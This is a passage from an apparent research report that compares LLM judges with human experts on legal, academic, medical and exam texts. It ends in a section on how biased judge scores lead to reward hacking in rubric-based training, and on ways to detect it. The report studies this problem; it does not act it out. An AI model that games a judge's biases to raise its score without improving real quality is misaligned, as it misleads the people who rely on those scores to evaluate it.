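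The committee gave Claude, GPT-4.1 and Bielik zero for legal provisions, each for different reasons. Claude misread important provisions and cited articles that do not exist. GPT-4.1 cited only the provisions already mentioned in the case, and added earlier rulings that were irrelevant or misapplied. Bielik also repeated provisions from the case, but with so little interpretation that the committee found no legal reasoning to assess. GPT-4o, as the LLM judge, gave each of them 28 points.

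GPT-4o's prompt included the correct legal analysis, so lack of information can't fully explain these scores. That analysis said, for example, that one adjudicator could hear the case, but all three rulings named a panel of three. GPT-4o could have found that error by comparing the texts. Reference answers helped judges much more in the tests on finance and solar cells, perhaps because those answers usually had a single result to match. A ruling can reach the right result on the wrong legal grounds, as Claude's largely did.

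Three rulings are a very small sample, and GPT-4o is now an old model. The committee knew that AI had written the rulings, which may have made it harsher, though its members said the rulings were too poor for this to matter. General harshness would not easily explain why the committee and GPT-4o disagreed so much more about law than about language.

### Student essays

OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, a Cambridge-led study from May 2026, compared marks from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash with the official marks for 761 student psychology essays from three British universities. The researchers tried 27 prompts with each model on a fifth of the essays and kept the best one. They then averaged the three models' marks, giving more weight to the models that had been more accurate.

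| University (May 2026 study) | Same degree class | Average difference in marks | Weighted kappa | Spearman's ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

A degree class is a band of marks, such as a First or an Upper Second. The Cambridge kappa is close to what researchers usually find between two human markers, but the other two kappas are lower. The models' marks matched each other much more closely than they matched the human markers' marks, with a weighted kappa above 0.74 for every pair of models.

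All three models gave marks closer to the middle than the human markers did. An essay that a human marked at 75 received several points less from each model, and an essay marked at 50 received several points more. The models' marks were 47% to 82% as spread out as the human marks, depending on the model and university.

Part of this pattern would appear even if the models used the full range of marks. When two sets of marks are imperfectly correlated, an essay that is extreme in one set will tend to be less extreme in the other:

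expected AI mark = AI average + r × (AI spread / human spread) × (human mark − human average)

Suppose human and AI marks both average 62, have equal spreads and correlate at r = 0.5. An essay that a human marked at 75 would then have an expected AI mark of 62 + 0.5 × 13 = 68.5. If the AI marks had only 60% of the human spread, the expected mark would fall to 65.9. Of that 9.1-point gap, 6.5 points come from ordinary disagreement and the rest from the narrower range. Random errors by human markers also widen the human spread, so the models' narrower range isn't entirely a fault.

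OpRaise also found that the models gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider vocabulary, had more complex sentences and connected their ideas more explicitly. These relationships were small, and the one with vocabulary was the strongest. The same features had almost no relationship with the human marks. The models therefore responded to aspects of style that the human markers ignored, or to some other quality that goes with them.

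This is not evidence of a concreteness bias, because an essay can get a wide vocabulary from varied ordinary words as well as from technical terms. The closest measure to specificity was the number of entities an essay mentioned, which OpRaise combined with connecting words and other signs of how ideas link together. The study also did not compare marks on each criterion, so it can't show which faults the human markers penalised and the models missed.

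Kay, Rutherford and colleagues compared marks on individual criteria in *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026). They had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 Instant mark 50 first-year bioscience essays on seven criteria, each out of 100. Each model marked the essays in four ways: with only the rubric, with the rubric and all the essays in one chat, with human marks as a guide, and with human marks and written feedback.

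The human markers' overall marks averaged 66.1. The models' averages ranged from 3.6 points lower to 7.3 points higher, so the overall marks looked fairly close. But GPT-4o's average was up to 16.1 points too high on the "Content" criterion and up to 8 points too low on "Presentation". These errors partly cancelled when the researchers combined the criteria into one mark.

The differences were even larger on single essays, where the models' overall marks ranged from 24 points below the human mark to 21 above it, and their organisation marks ranged from 37 below to 40 above. Giving the models human marks and feedback improved agreement only modestly and inconsistently.

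Kay and colleagues conclude that the models broadly recognise better and weaker essays, but their results support only a very weak version of this claim. The expected AI mark rose by 0.038 points for each extra point in the human mark, so an essay that a human placed 30 points above another would get only about 1 point more from a model. The expected AI mark was about 16 points above the human mark when the human gave 50, and about 13 points below it when the human gave 80.

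The high marks for content resemble the Polish result, since content probably depends more on subject knowledge than presentation does. But the models' averages were closest to the human ones on a criterion called "Justification", and they could be too harsh on presentation, so they don't simply mark style well and substance badly. Only one person marked each essay, so some of the differences may be due to that person's mistakes. More advanced work may be harder for LLMs to assess. Kay and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which LLM critiques of doctoral theses agreed very poorly with human assessments.

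### Medical advice in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared how LLM judges and local doctors rated advice for community health workers in Rwanda. They used 524 questions from health workers, each with five answers by LLMs and one by a Rwandan clinician, for a total of about 3,000 answers.

Six doctors from a district hospital worked in two groups of three. In each group, two doctors scored the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus, logical reasoning and the likelihood of harm. If their scores differed by more than one point, they discussed the case with the third doctor, and the researchers dropped the 18 cases that remained unresolved. The LLM judges received the same criteria, four scored examples and an instruction to ignore length.

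A judge matched the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs. The last column of the table shows the effect of length as an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means the odds of a higher score double with each standard deviation of extra length, and a ratio of 1 means length has no effect.

| Judge (July 2026 study) | Criteria matched, out of 11 | Odds ratio for length |
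|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 4 | 2.57 |
| MedGemma (medical model) | 3 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 1.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 3.38 |
| GPT-OSS | 0 | 1.98 |
| Doctors | – | 1.20 |

The best weighted combination of judges matched the doctors on 5 of the 11 criteria. Gemini was too generous on 8 criteria and GPT-5 was too harsh on 8, so the judges didn't all miss the same faults. GPT-5 matched the doctors on few criteria, even though its ratings favored length no more than theirs did. Removing the effect of length would therefore not be enough to make a judge agree with the doctors.

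Matching an average is also a weak form of agreement, because a judge can do so while giving high scores to the wrong answers. In the study's pairwise comparisons, the weighted kappa averaged 0.22 between a judge and a doctor, 0.32 between two doctors and 0.53 between two judges. The doctors' limited agreement with each other makes them an uncertain standard, but the judges shared views that the doctors did not.

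The judges failed most consistently on demographic bias, meaning advice that treats people differently because of their age, sex, ethnicity or income. The doctors saw some bias in the answers, but almost every judge gave almost every answer a perfect score. We can't tell from the scores whether the judges failed to notice the bias or disagreed about what counts as bias.

Every judge except GPT-5 was also too generous when scoring whether an answer contained unnecessary content, but the judges were not as lenient about missing information. This fits the idea that judges reward apparent coverage, since extra material doesn't leave any expected topic uncovered. The extra material was not necessarily false or specific.

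Diekmann (2025), in *LLMs as Medical Safety Judges*, found that LLMs were highly accurate at judging whether answers to patients agreed with scientific consensus. They had more trouble judging empathy and how much harm an answer could cause. To assess harm, a judge has to predict what a patient might do with the advice as well as check whether each statement in it is true.

### Advice on diet and mental health

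An earlier study, *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), compared dietitians and psychologists with GPT-4, now a very old model. Dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time and with GPT-4 64% of the time, while psychologists agreed with each other 72% of the time and with GPT-4 60% of the time.

These gaps look larger after correcting for chance agreement. If experts and GPT-4 each preferred the two models' answers equally often, they would agree 50% of the time by chance. Kappa would then be 0.28 between GPT-4 and the dietitians and 0.50 among the dietitians. In mental health, it would be 0.20 between GPT-4 and the experts and 0.44 among the experts.

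The researchers also asked which answer was better on particular qualities. On accuracy, GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 56% of the time and with the psychologists 80% of the time. The researchers suggest that conflicting diet advice and misinformation in the training data may explain the difference. But each percentage is based on only about ten questions, so one changed verdict would move it by roughly ten percentage points.

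In their explanations, dietitians rejected outdated ideas about food, misleading claims about carbohydrates, and advice that didn't warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. Psychologists rejected treatments without good evidence and an answer that suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations mostly repeated points from the answers and included none of these problems. GPT-4 may still have detected them, because the researchers asked it for only two or three sentences of explanation, after it had chosen.

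GPT-4 often treated the more detailed answer as the clearer one, while the experts preferred simple language and worried that too much information could confuse or alarm a client. The experts still valued specific details that were correct and useful to the client. Dietitians liked exact advice about foods and nutrients, and one preferred an answer partly because it said "milk" instead of "dairy", which was more accurate.

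### Which missed faults involve false details?

In these studies, experts marked down faults that can be sorted into five types. The sorting is this report's interpretation, and none of the studies used these categories or counted how often each fault occurred.

| Type of fault | Example | Does it involve a false detail? |
|---|---|---|
| Misapplied authority | GPT-4.1's ruling relied on earlier rulings that were irrelevant to the case. | Partly. The source is real, but it doesn't support the point. |
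| Invented or superseded source | Claude's ruling cited articles of law that do not exist. | Yes, if the source is invented. An outdated claim can be specific or vague. |
| Faulty inference | An answer suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. | No. The symptoms may be correct. |
| Omitted decisive point | Bielik's ruling left out important claims made in the appeal. | No. The text has too little detail. |
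| Local context | Rwandan doctors saw demographic bias that LLM judges did not. | Usually not. The advice may be accurate but unsuitable. |

Invented sources are the clearest case of false specificity, and checking whether the source exists would expose them.

A misapplied source would pass a check for citations. To catch it, the judge has to read the source and compare it with the claim, which is harder. Some models can recognise a poor fit between evidence and claim. In Pradhan and Goley's tests, an unsuitable statistical method hardly changed the models' estimates. But GPT-4o gave no sign of recognising a poor fit in the Polish rulings.

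Outdated advice is also hard for an LLM judge to catch, because it may have been correct when the judge's training data was written. A judge that relies on that data could repeat the writer's mistake, but a dietitian who follows current guidelines would notice that the advice had changed.

Checking individual facts would not catch faulty inference. For example, GPT-4.1's description of the Polish case was generally accurate, but it misidentified the legal issue and created a problem that was not in the case. The committee gave it 5 out of 30 for its analysis of the facts, and GPT-4o gave it 27.

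The evidence on omissions is mixed. GPT-4o gave Bielik's incomplete ruling 85 points even though it had the correct analysis to compare with, and GPT-4's explanations did not mention gaps in the diet and mental health answers. But in Rwanda, the judges handled missing information better than irrelevant information. LLM judges may detect that an expected topic is missing more easily than they can identify which missing point would change the conclusion.

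The evidence on local context is also mixed. In the Rwandan study, the LLM judges almost completely failed to detect demographic bias, but they did not fail this way on a separate criterion about local culture and resources. When the judges read answers in Kinyarwanda instead of English, MedGemma's scores moved 0.24 points further from the doctors' on the five-point scale and GPT-5's moved 0.12 points further, while GPT-OSS's moved 0.13 points closer. Williams and colleagues suggest that including local clinical guidelines in the prompt might help, but they did not test this.

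The Polish marks give a rough idea of how much false specificity could matter. Legal provisions, the criterion that false citations affect most directly, account for 45% of the gap between GPT-4o's marks and the committee's. Some of this comes from other faults, since the committee's comments on the individual rulings mention invented provisions only for Claude. False dates and costs may also have lowered the committee's marks on other criteria. But even if GPT-4o had given zero for legal provisions, as the committee did, the three rulings would have received 60, 62 and 57 points, all above the pass mark of 50.

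## When do LLM judges match experts, and when is low agreement misleading?

LLM judges match experts most closely when they check explicit criteria or compare a text with a reference answer, and when the texts differ clearly in quality. In several studies from 2025 and 2026, judges agreed with experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other. Low agreement is misleading when the experts disagree or the texts are all about equally good, because even an excellent judge would have a low agreement score. High agreement can mislead too, since judges may all adopt the same one of several defensible readings, or predict experts' scores without evaluating the work.

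### Studies in which judges did about as well as experts

| Texts | Judge and date | Measure | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social science papers | GPT-5 Pro, April 2026 | Spearman's ρ | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Answers on finance and law | GPT-4.1, November 2025 | Kappa | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| Questions and answers about intelligence reports | GPT-5.4, October 2026 | Same score | 73% | 75% |
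| Machine learning reports | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Same choice | 68% | 58% |

The social science papers come from The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to evaluate working papers and publishes their reviews. In *Just Ask the Model*, Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Pro 60 of these papers and the experts' rubric. For each paper, GPT-5 Pro wrote an assessment of about 1,000 words and then gave scores from 0 to 100 on seven criteria, without being able to look anything up. The comparison of scores covers 45 papers, most of which had two expert evaluators.

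GPT-5 Pro's overall scores correlated at 0.52 (Spearman's ρ) with the experts' average, while two experts' scores for the same paper correlated at 0.43. An average is less noisy than a single expert's score, so this comparison favours GPT-5 Pro. A standard correction for this lowers GPT-5 Pro's correlation to 0.44, about the same as that between two experts. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.26 to 0.70 for GPT-5 Pro before the correction and 0.13 to 0.66 for the experts.

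The result also depends on the measure. By Pearson's r, the experts agreed with each other more (0.57) than GPT-5 Pro agreed with them (0.34). Extreme scores affect Pearson's r more than they affect rank correlations, and GPT-5 Pro differed most from the experts on papers the experts rated very high or very low. *Public Research Evaluation*, which presents earlier results from the same project on 40 papers, reports a Spearman's ρ of 0.67, a Pearson's r of 0.43 and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12. Alpha is lower partly because it counts differences in how generous the raters are, which correlations ignore.

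The next table gives Spearman's ρ for each criterion. The last column extends the correction for averaging to every criterion except open science, where the experts' agreement was too low to calculate it.

| Criterion | Experts with each other | GPT-5 Pro with experts' average | GPT-5 Pro with one expert (corrected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
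| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | – |

Relative to the experts, GPT-5 Pro did best on criteria where the experts barely agreed with each other. On claims and evidence, the criterion closest to accuracy, it did slightly worse than a second expert would have, but 45 papers are too few to confirm such a small gap.

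A judge can give scores similar to the experts' without finding the same faults. Klotzbücher and colleagues had the newer GPT-5.2 Pro list the main problems in 14 papers and compared its lists with the experts' criticisms. It raised nearly all the experts' concerns on some papers but missed important ones on others. GPT-5.2 Pro also decided which of its own points matched the experts', so these results need a human check.

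In finance and law, the judges had a more specific task. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks based on their work, each with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria describe faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the US tax code. Two experts and three LLM judges checked which criteria the answers to 101 tasks met. Average kappa with the experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the experts.

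This is good evidence that LLMs can apply experts' criteria. It is weaker evidence that they can evaluate an answer by themselves, because the professionals had already decided which points mattered. An invented detail also doesn't lower an answer's score unless one of the criteria covers it.

*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi et al., 2026) used GPT-5.4 to check questions and answers that another LLM had written about geopolitical and intelligence reports. GPT-5.4 and three analysts rated six qualities on a three-point scale, including whether the source passages supported the answer. GPT-5.4 gave the same score as the two more lenient analysts 80% and 75% of the time, and the same score as the strictest analyst 63% of the time. The paper's published averages imply that the two lenient analysts gave the same score as each other about 88% of the time. GPT-5.4's agreement with the analysts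 was therefore within the range of human agreement, but lower than the agreement between those two. Solopova and colleagues nonetheless conclude that GPT-5.4 matched the two lenient analysts about as well as they matched each other.

An automated research system wrote the machine learning reports. For *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 people online who had graduate degrees and relevant expertise, and had five of them compare each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5 agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It also agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs. With so few pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 68% figure runs from 54% to 80%, so GPT-5.5 may agree with an expert no more often than another expert would.

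The 2026 review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* covers 134 studies. Among those that compared LLM judges with human experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied substantially between tasks. This doesn't show whether a second expert would have agreed more closely with the first. Most of the evidence also concerns older methods and models. GPT-4o was a judge in 34 of the studies, and only 6 gave the judge evidence retrieved from outside sources.

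### How noise in experts' scores limits agreement

The more an expert's scores vary for reasons unrelated to the text, the less any judge can agree with them. If an expert gives the same report 7 out of 10 on Monday and 5 on Friday, no single score from a judge can match both.

A rater's reliability is the share of the variation in their scores that reflects real differences between the texts. The rest is noise. If two experts make independent errors of similar size, the correlation between their scores estimates the reliability of each. The correlation between a judge and an expert is then

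observed correlation = true correlation × √(expert's reliability × judge's reliability)

The true correlation is what researchers would find if neither rater's scores contained any noise. Even if it were a perfect 1, an expert with a reliability of 0.36 and a judge with a reliability of 0.9 would correlate at only

√(0.36 × 0.9) ≈ 0.57

Averaging several experts' scores cancels some of their noise. If each of k experts has a reliability of r, then

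reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Averaging the ratings of five experts, each with a reliability of 0.36, would give a reliability of 0.738. This would raise the highest possible correlation with the judge to √(0.738 × 0.9) ≈ 0.81 without any change in the judge.

The assumption that judges are more consistent than experts is plausible for strong models. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that 92.3% of GPT-5's 480 responses were stable when researchers repeatedly asked it the same questions about two papers on microbes and cancer. But percent agreement isn't the same as reliability, and a judge can repeat the same mistake every time.

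A consistent judge adds little noise, so it should agree with an expert more than a second expert does. This makes matching the agreement between experts a fairly easy test. If GPT-5 Pro had a reliability of 0.9 and measured exactly what The Unjournal's experts have in common, its scores would correlate with one expert's at about √(0.43 × 0.9) ≈ 0.62. The observed correlation was 0.44, which implies a true correlation of about 0.71. Using Pearson's r instead gives a true correlation of only about 0.43.

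Noise also limits percent agreement. The experts who compared machine learning reports agreed with each other 58% of the time. This would happen if each expert had a 70% chance of choosing the more popular report in a pair, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. A judge that always chose the more popular report would then agree with individual experts 70% of the time. GPT-5.5's 68% agreement is close to that limit, so it may have predicted the experts' shared preferences almost as well as possible.

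Noise in expert ratings can't explain a judge's low agreement with experts when the experts agree with each other. In LitReview Arena, experts usually agreed about which literature review was more useful, but Qwen3-235B often disagreed with them. Noise also can't explain why one judge fails when another succeeds on the same texts. On the computer science surveys in LongJudgeBench, GPT-5.2's ranking barely correlated with the experts', while DeepSeek-V4-Flash's correlated strongly. Both judges were compared with the same expert rankings, so the difference must come from the judges.

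### How similar quality lowers agreement

Agreement also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. Suppose a judge's scores are typically wrong by five points out of 100. It will easily rank three reports that deserve 20, 50 and 80, but it will often misorder three that deserve 48, 50 and 52.

Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Let r be the correlation between judge and experts on a varied set of texts, and let u be the standard deviation of the experts' scores in a narrower set divided by their standard deviation in the varied set. The correlation in the narrower set is

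narrow correlation = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

If the correlation is 0.7 on the varied set and the narrower set varies only 40% as much, this gives

0.4 × 0.7 / √(1 − 0.49 + 0.16 × 0.49) ≈ 0.37

The formula assumes that the judge's scores rise in a straight line with the experts' and that its errors are equally large throughout the range. It also implies that a researcher could raise a correlation from 0.37 to 0.7 by adding enough very good and very bad texts, without improving the judge.

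Experts also agree less with each other when the texts they rate are similar in quality. For example, if real differences in quality make up 36% of the variation in an expert's scores and noise makes up the other 64%, the expert's reliability is 0.36. If the spread of those real differences shrinks to 40% of its former size and the noise stays the same, their variance falls to 0.16 × 0.36 = 0.058, and reliability falls to 0.058 / (0.058 + 0.64), or about 0.08. A judge's agreement with experts is therefore most informative when compared with the experts' agreement with each other on the same texts.

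Most questions and answers in GeopoliticalQA got the top score, which raises the agreement expected by chance and so lowers kappa. On whether a question suited its source document, all three analysts gave the same score 71% of the time, but the average kappa between pairs of them was only 0.12. One analyst was stricter than the others, which also lowered kappa.

*Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026) also found that several models, using only titles and abstracts, accurately separated articles that experts had recommended from other articles but struggled to distinguish levels of quality. The narrow range of quality probably explains part of this difficulty. The second task was also harder because the models had to reproduce the experts' comments and reasons for recommending an article.

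### Judges that agree on one of two readings

Agreement among LLM judges can hide a legitimate dispute among experts. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with three examiners for the Thai bar exam. The examiners wrote three questions with reference answers, then each graded the same 15 answers. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro graded those 15 answers using the same grading rules and reference answers.

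Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 among the judges (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 0.91) and 0.36 among the examiners (−0.09 to 0.71). The judges look much more reliable entirely because of one question. On the other two questions together, both groups had an alpha of 0.75.

The disputed question was about a company director's authority to bind the company. Three candidates reached the right conclusion but didn't cite the provision that decides the case, an exception for people who deal with the company in good faith. The grading rules give 0–1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7–8 for one with good reasoning. They don't specify how to grade an answer that omits the decisive provision.

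| Disputed answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The judges mentioned the missing provision in all nine of their explanations, but none treated it as fatal. Akarajaradwong and colleagues then extended the test to 26 LLM judges. Of these, 22 gave the three answers an average of at least 5, close to the two lenient examiners' scores. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came near the strict examiner's scores, with an average of 2.33, and even it gave one of the answers 5.5.

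The judges' high alpha therefore shows that they share a reading of the rules, but that reading may be wrong. If the omission should ruin an answer, almost all the judges make the same mistake, and adding more judges would not correct it. Choosing a judge by its agreement with the examiners' average would also favour the lenient reading, since two of the three examiners held it. With only three disputed answers and one strict examiner, the study can't show how common each reading is among Thai examiners.

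The dispute also shows a limit of the noise formulas. They treat disagreement between experts as random error, but Examiner A's low scores followed a consistent view of the rules. Averaging the three examiners' scores gives each disputed answer about 5 points, a score that no examiner gave.

On the full set of 15 answers, the three main judges agreed with the examiners about as much as the examiners agreed with each other. The judges' average Pearson correlation with the examiners ranged from 0.57 to 0.68, compared with an average of 0.60 among the examiners.

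### Judges that may be guessing

A judge can also agree with experts without evaluating the evidence. In *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026) studied 58 journal articles from the University of Sheffield's Information School, which the school had graded to prepare for a national research assessment. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each article 30 times in each of several formats, from the title and abstract alone to the complete PDF. Their average scores correlated positively and moderately with the school's grades.

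The PDF was the only format with all the text, figures and references, but the scores based on it had the third-lowest correlation with the school's grades. Langfeldt and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were guessing the grades. This is weak evidence, because the researchers tested PDFs only with Gemini, which gave 3 out of 4 in 95% of its 1,740 PDF reviews. That left little variation to compare with the grades.

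The results for abstracts better support the guessing explanation. No format was consistently best, so models that saw only a title and abstract did about as well as models that saw the full text. An abstract usually can't show whether the data support the conclusions. A model that predicts grades equally well without the rest of the article is probably relying on general signs of quality, such as the topic and the type of method. Langfeldt and colleagues also suggest that the full text doesn't help because models struggle to find the relevant information in long documents.

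The models' written reviews also fit the guessing explanation. When GPT-4o was given only an abstract, its review criticised one study for omitting details about its participants and data coding that were in the full article. The school's reviewers thought another study's results might be useful locally but were unlikely to matter elsewhere. Gemini's review noted limits on how far the results would generalise but still praised the study's "international excellence".

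Because staff had submitted what they considered their best work, the articles probably varied little in quality. The correlations may therefore understate how well the models would predict grades across a wider range of research. They may also overstate how well the models evaluate research, since a paper with false data could score well if its abstract is plausible. Researchers can test whether a judge is guessing by withholding the evidence an expert would need and checking whether the judge's agreement with experts falls.

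### What separates high-agreement studies from low-agreement ones

Explicit criteria help because they specify what the experts consider important. In LongJudgeBench, adding a rubric brought every judge's agreement with experts on research reports close to the experts' agreement with each other. The Thai judges and examiners disagreed mainly on points the grading rules didn't cover. But criteria aren't enough for every judge. In the study of investment reports, three judges had the same detailed guidance, and only one agreed closely with the experts.

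Reference answers produced the largest measured gains, at least for questions with a definite answer. Claude Opus 5.5 graded answers about solar cells almost perfectly once it could see the correct ones. The results for open-ended legal work are mixed. GPT-4o gave three failing Polish rulings nearly full marks despite having the correct legal analysis, while the models that judged the Thai exam, given a similar kind of reference, did about as well as examiners. Those models were much newer than GPT-4o, so their better result may reflect progress in the models as well as differences between the exams. A reference answer isn't always necessary, since GPT-5 Pro had none when it scored The Unjournal's papers.

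Any judge will tend to agree with experts more often when the texts differ clearly in quality. The judge of computer science reports agreed with experts far more often when one system was much better than when the two were similar. We should therefore expect lower agreement in a study of drafts from the same strong system than in one that mixes strong and weak systems, even with the same judge.

Agreement also tends to be lower when the human raters know more about the subject. GPT-4 agreed with lay users about diet advice more often than with dietitians. The LLM judge of computer science reports correlated better with near-experts than with deep experts, though the difference could be due to chance. The participants who compared machine learning reports had relevant degrees but didn't necessarily work on the reports' topics, so GPT-5.5's 68% may not hold for deep experts.

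Explicit criteria can partly make up for a judge's lack of expertise. In *PRBench*, professionals with knowledge of each topic wrote the criteria, and the judge only had to check whether an answer met them. GPT-5 Pro had to identify the problems in each of The Unjournal's papers itself, and its scores agreed with the experts' less on claims and evidence than on methods.

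## What happens when texts are selected or models trained by such a judge?

A small bias in an LLM judge has larger effects when its scores decide which draft to keep or how to train the model that writes the texts, because both processes favour whatever raises the score. In experiments from 2026, models trained on rubric scores covered more of the points in the rubric, but LLM judges that didn't see the rubric usually preferred the models' answers from before training. One study got much better results from a reward that also checked facts and penalised unnecessary material. Most of this evidence comes from LLM judges, not human experts.

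### Choosing the best of several drafts

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N drafts, a judge scores them, and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose the drafts' accuracy, specificity and scores all follow normal distributions, and we measure each in standard deviations from its average. The highest of 16 scores will then be about 1.77 standard deviations above the average. If the scores correlate with accuracy at ρ, the chosen draft's expected accuracy rises by

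gain in accuracy = 1.77 × ρ

The same formula works for specificity. Here are the gains for two judges whose scores both correlate with specificity at 0.7:

| Correlation with accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Gain in specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.06 | 1.24 |
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.24 |

Both judges choose a draft that is much more specific than average, so a reader can't tell from the amount of detail which judge chose it.

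The effect grows with the number of drafts. The highest score is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two drafts and 2.51 with a hundred. For the weaker judge, the gain in specificity rises from 0.39 with two drafts to 1.76 with a hundred, but the gain in accuracy rises only from 0.03 to 0.13.

Selection can lower accuracy even when the judge gives accuracy some weight. Suppose a judge's score is 0.3 × accuracy + 0.7 × specificity, both measured in standard deviations, plus enough noise to give the scores a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the writer often invents details, so accuracy and specificity correlate at −0.5. The score's correlation with accuracy is then 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.5 = −0.05. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 drafts would lower accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations on average and raise specificity by 0.97.

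The gain from selection depends on the correlation among drafts by the same writer on the same question. Range restriction usually makes this correlation lower than the one on a mixed benchmark. If it fell from 0.7 to 0.37, as in the earlier example, the gain from choosing among 16 drafts would be 0.65 standard deviations instead of 1.24, and each standard deviation would also be smaller.

### Revising reports to raise their scores

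*MARGEN* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used judge scores to revise market reports. Three separate parts, all running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, queried a database of Amazon orders, wrote the report, and reviewed it, scoring its clarity and layout from 1 to 10. The writing model revised each report until both scores reached 10 or four rounds had passed. Across 20 reports, first drafts averaged about 7 for clarity and 8 for layout, and the scores rose with each round.

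The rise in scores is weak evidence of improvement, since the reviewer's instructions suggested raising a score when the writer had followed its advice. Koshkin and colleagues therefore had the model compare earlier and later versions without knowing which was which, and it consistently chose the later ones. But the same model had reviewed and revised the reports, so it may have chosen the later versions because they had gained features it rates highly. The researchers also thought the later versions were clearly better, though only after a brief inspection.

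Two people then scored the 20 final reports. Their average scores for overall quality correlated at 0.6 with the scores from the judge's pairwise comparisons. Koshkin and colleagues proposed using the judge to pick the best of several reports. By the formula above, picking the best of 16 would raise human-rated quality by 1.06 standard deviations. But with only 20 reports, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.21 to 0.82, so the gain could be from 0.4 to 1.5 standard deviations.

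Nobody measured whether revision made the reports more accurate. Revision did encourage detail, because the reviewer's prompt asked whether the recommendations were specific. One published report advises a company to aim for 15% more sales to individual consumers in the first year, a target that is equally specific whether or not the sales data support it.

### Why training can do more damage than selection

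Best-of-N selection can only choose among drafts a model already produces, but training changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The updated model then writes the next batch of answers.

Suppose each round of training shifts the average draft as far as picking the best of 16 would, and the spread and correlations stay the same. After five rounds, the judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.05 with accuracy would raise accuracy by 0.44 standard deviations and specificity by 6.2. Real training is less regular, but it can build up a bias in the same way.

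*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides a judge's score into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores tends to cancel out over many answers, but a biased judge rewards the same features, such as length, every time, so training can keep increasing them. The paper defines reward hacking as training that increases the part of the score that comes from bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

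A bias that is the same for every answer does no such harm. If a judge gives every answer an extra point, the same answers still win. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses this fact to detect reward hacking. Every 20 training steps, the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers. A constant bias only shifts a judge's whole curve up or down, so if the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model being trained has learned something that the two judges score differently.

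The problem is older than rubric-based training. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Gao and colleagues, who trained models to score well on a reward model. After a certain point, more training lowered the models' scores on a second reward model, which the study used as the standard for true quality.

### Training on rubric scores

In the Scale AI study *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own rubric of weighted criteria. A judge marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was their share of the total weight. The judge was GPT-4o mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared answers from before and after training.

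For the medical model trained with the stronger judge, the panel's verdict depended on whether it used the rubric. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. These are the panel's average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality (May 2026 study) | Before training | After training |
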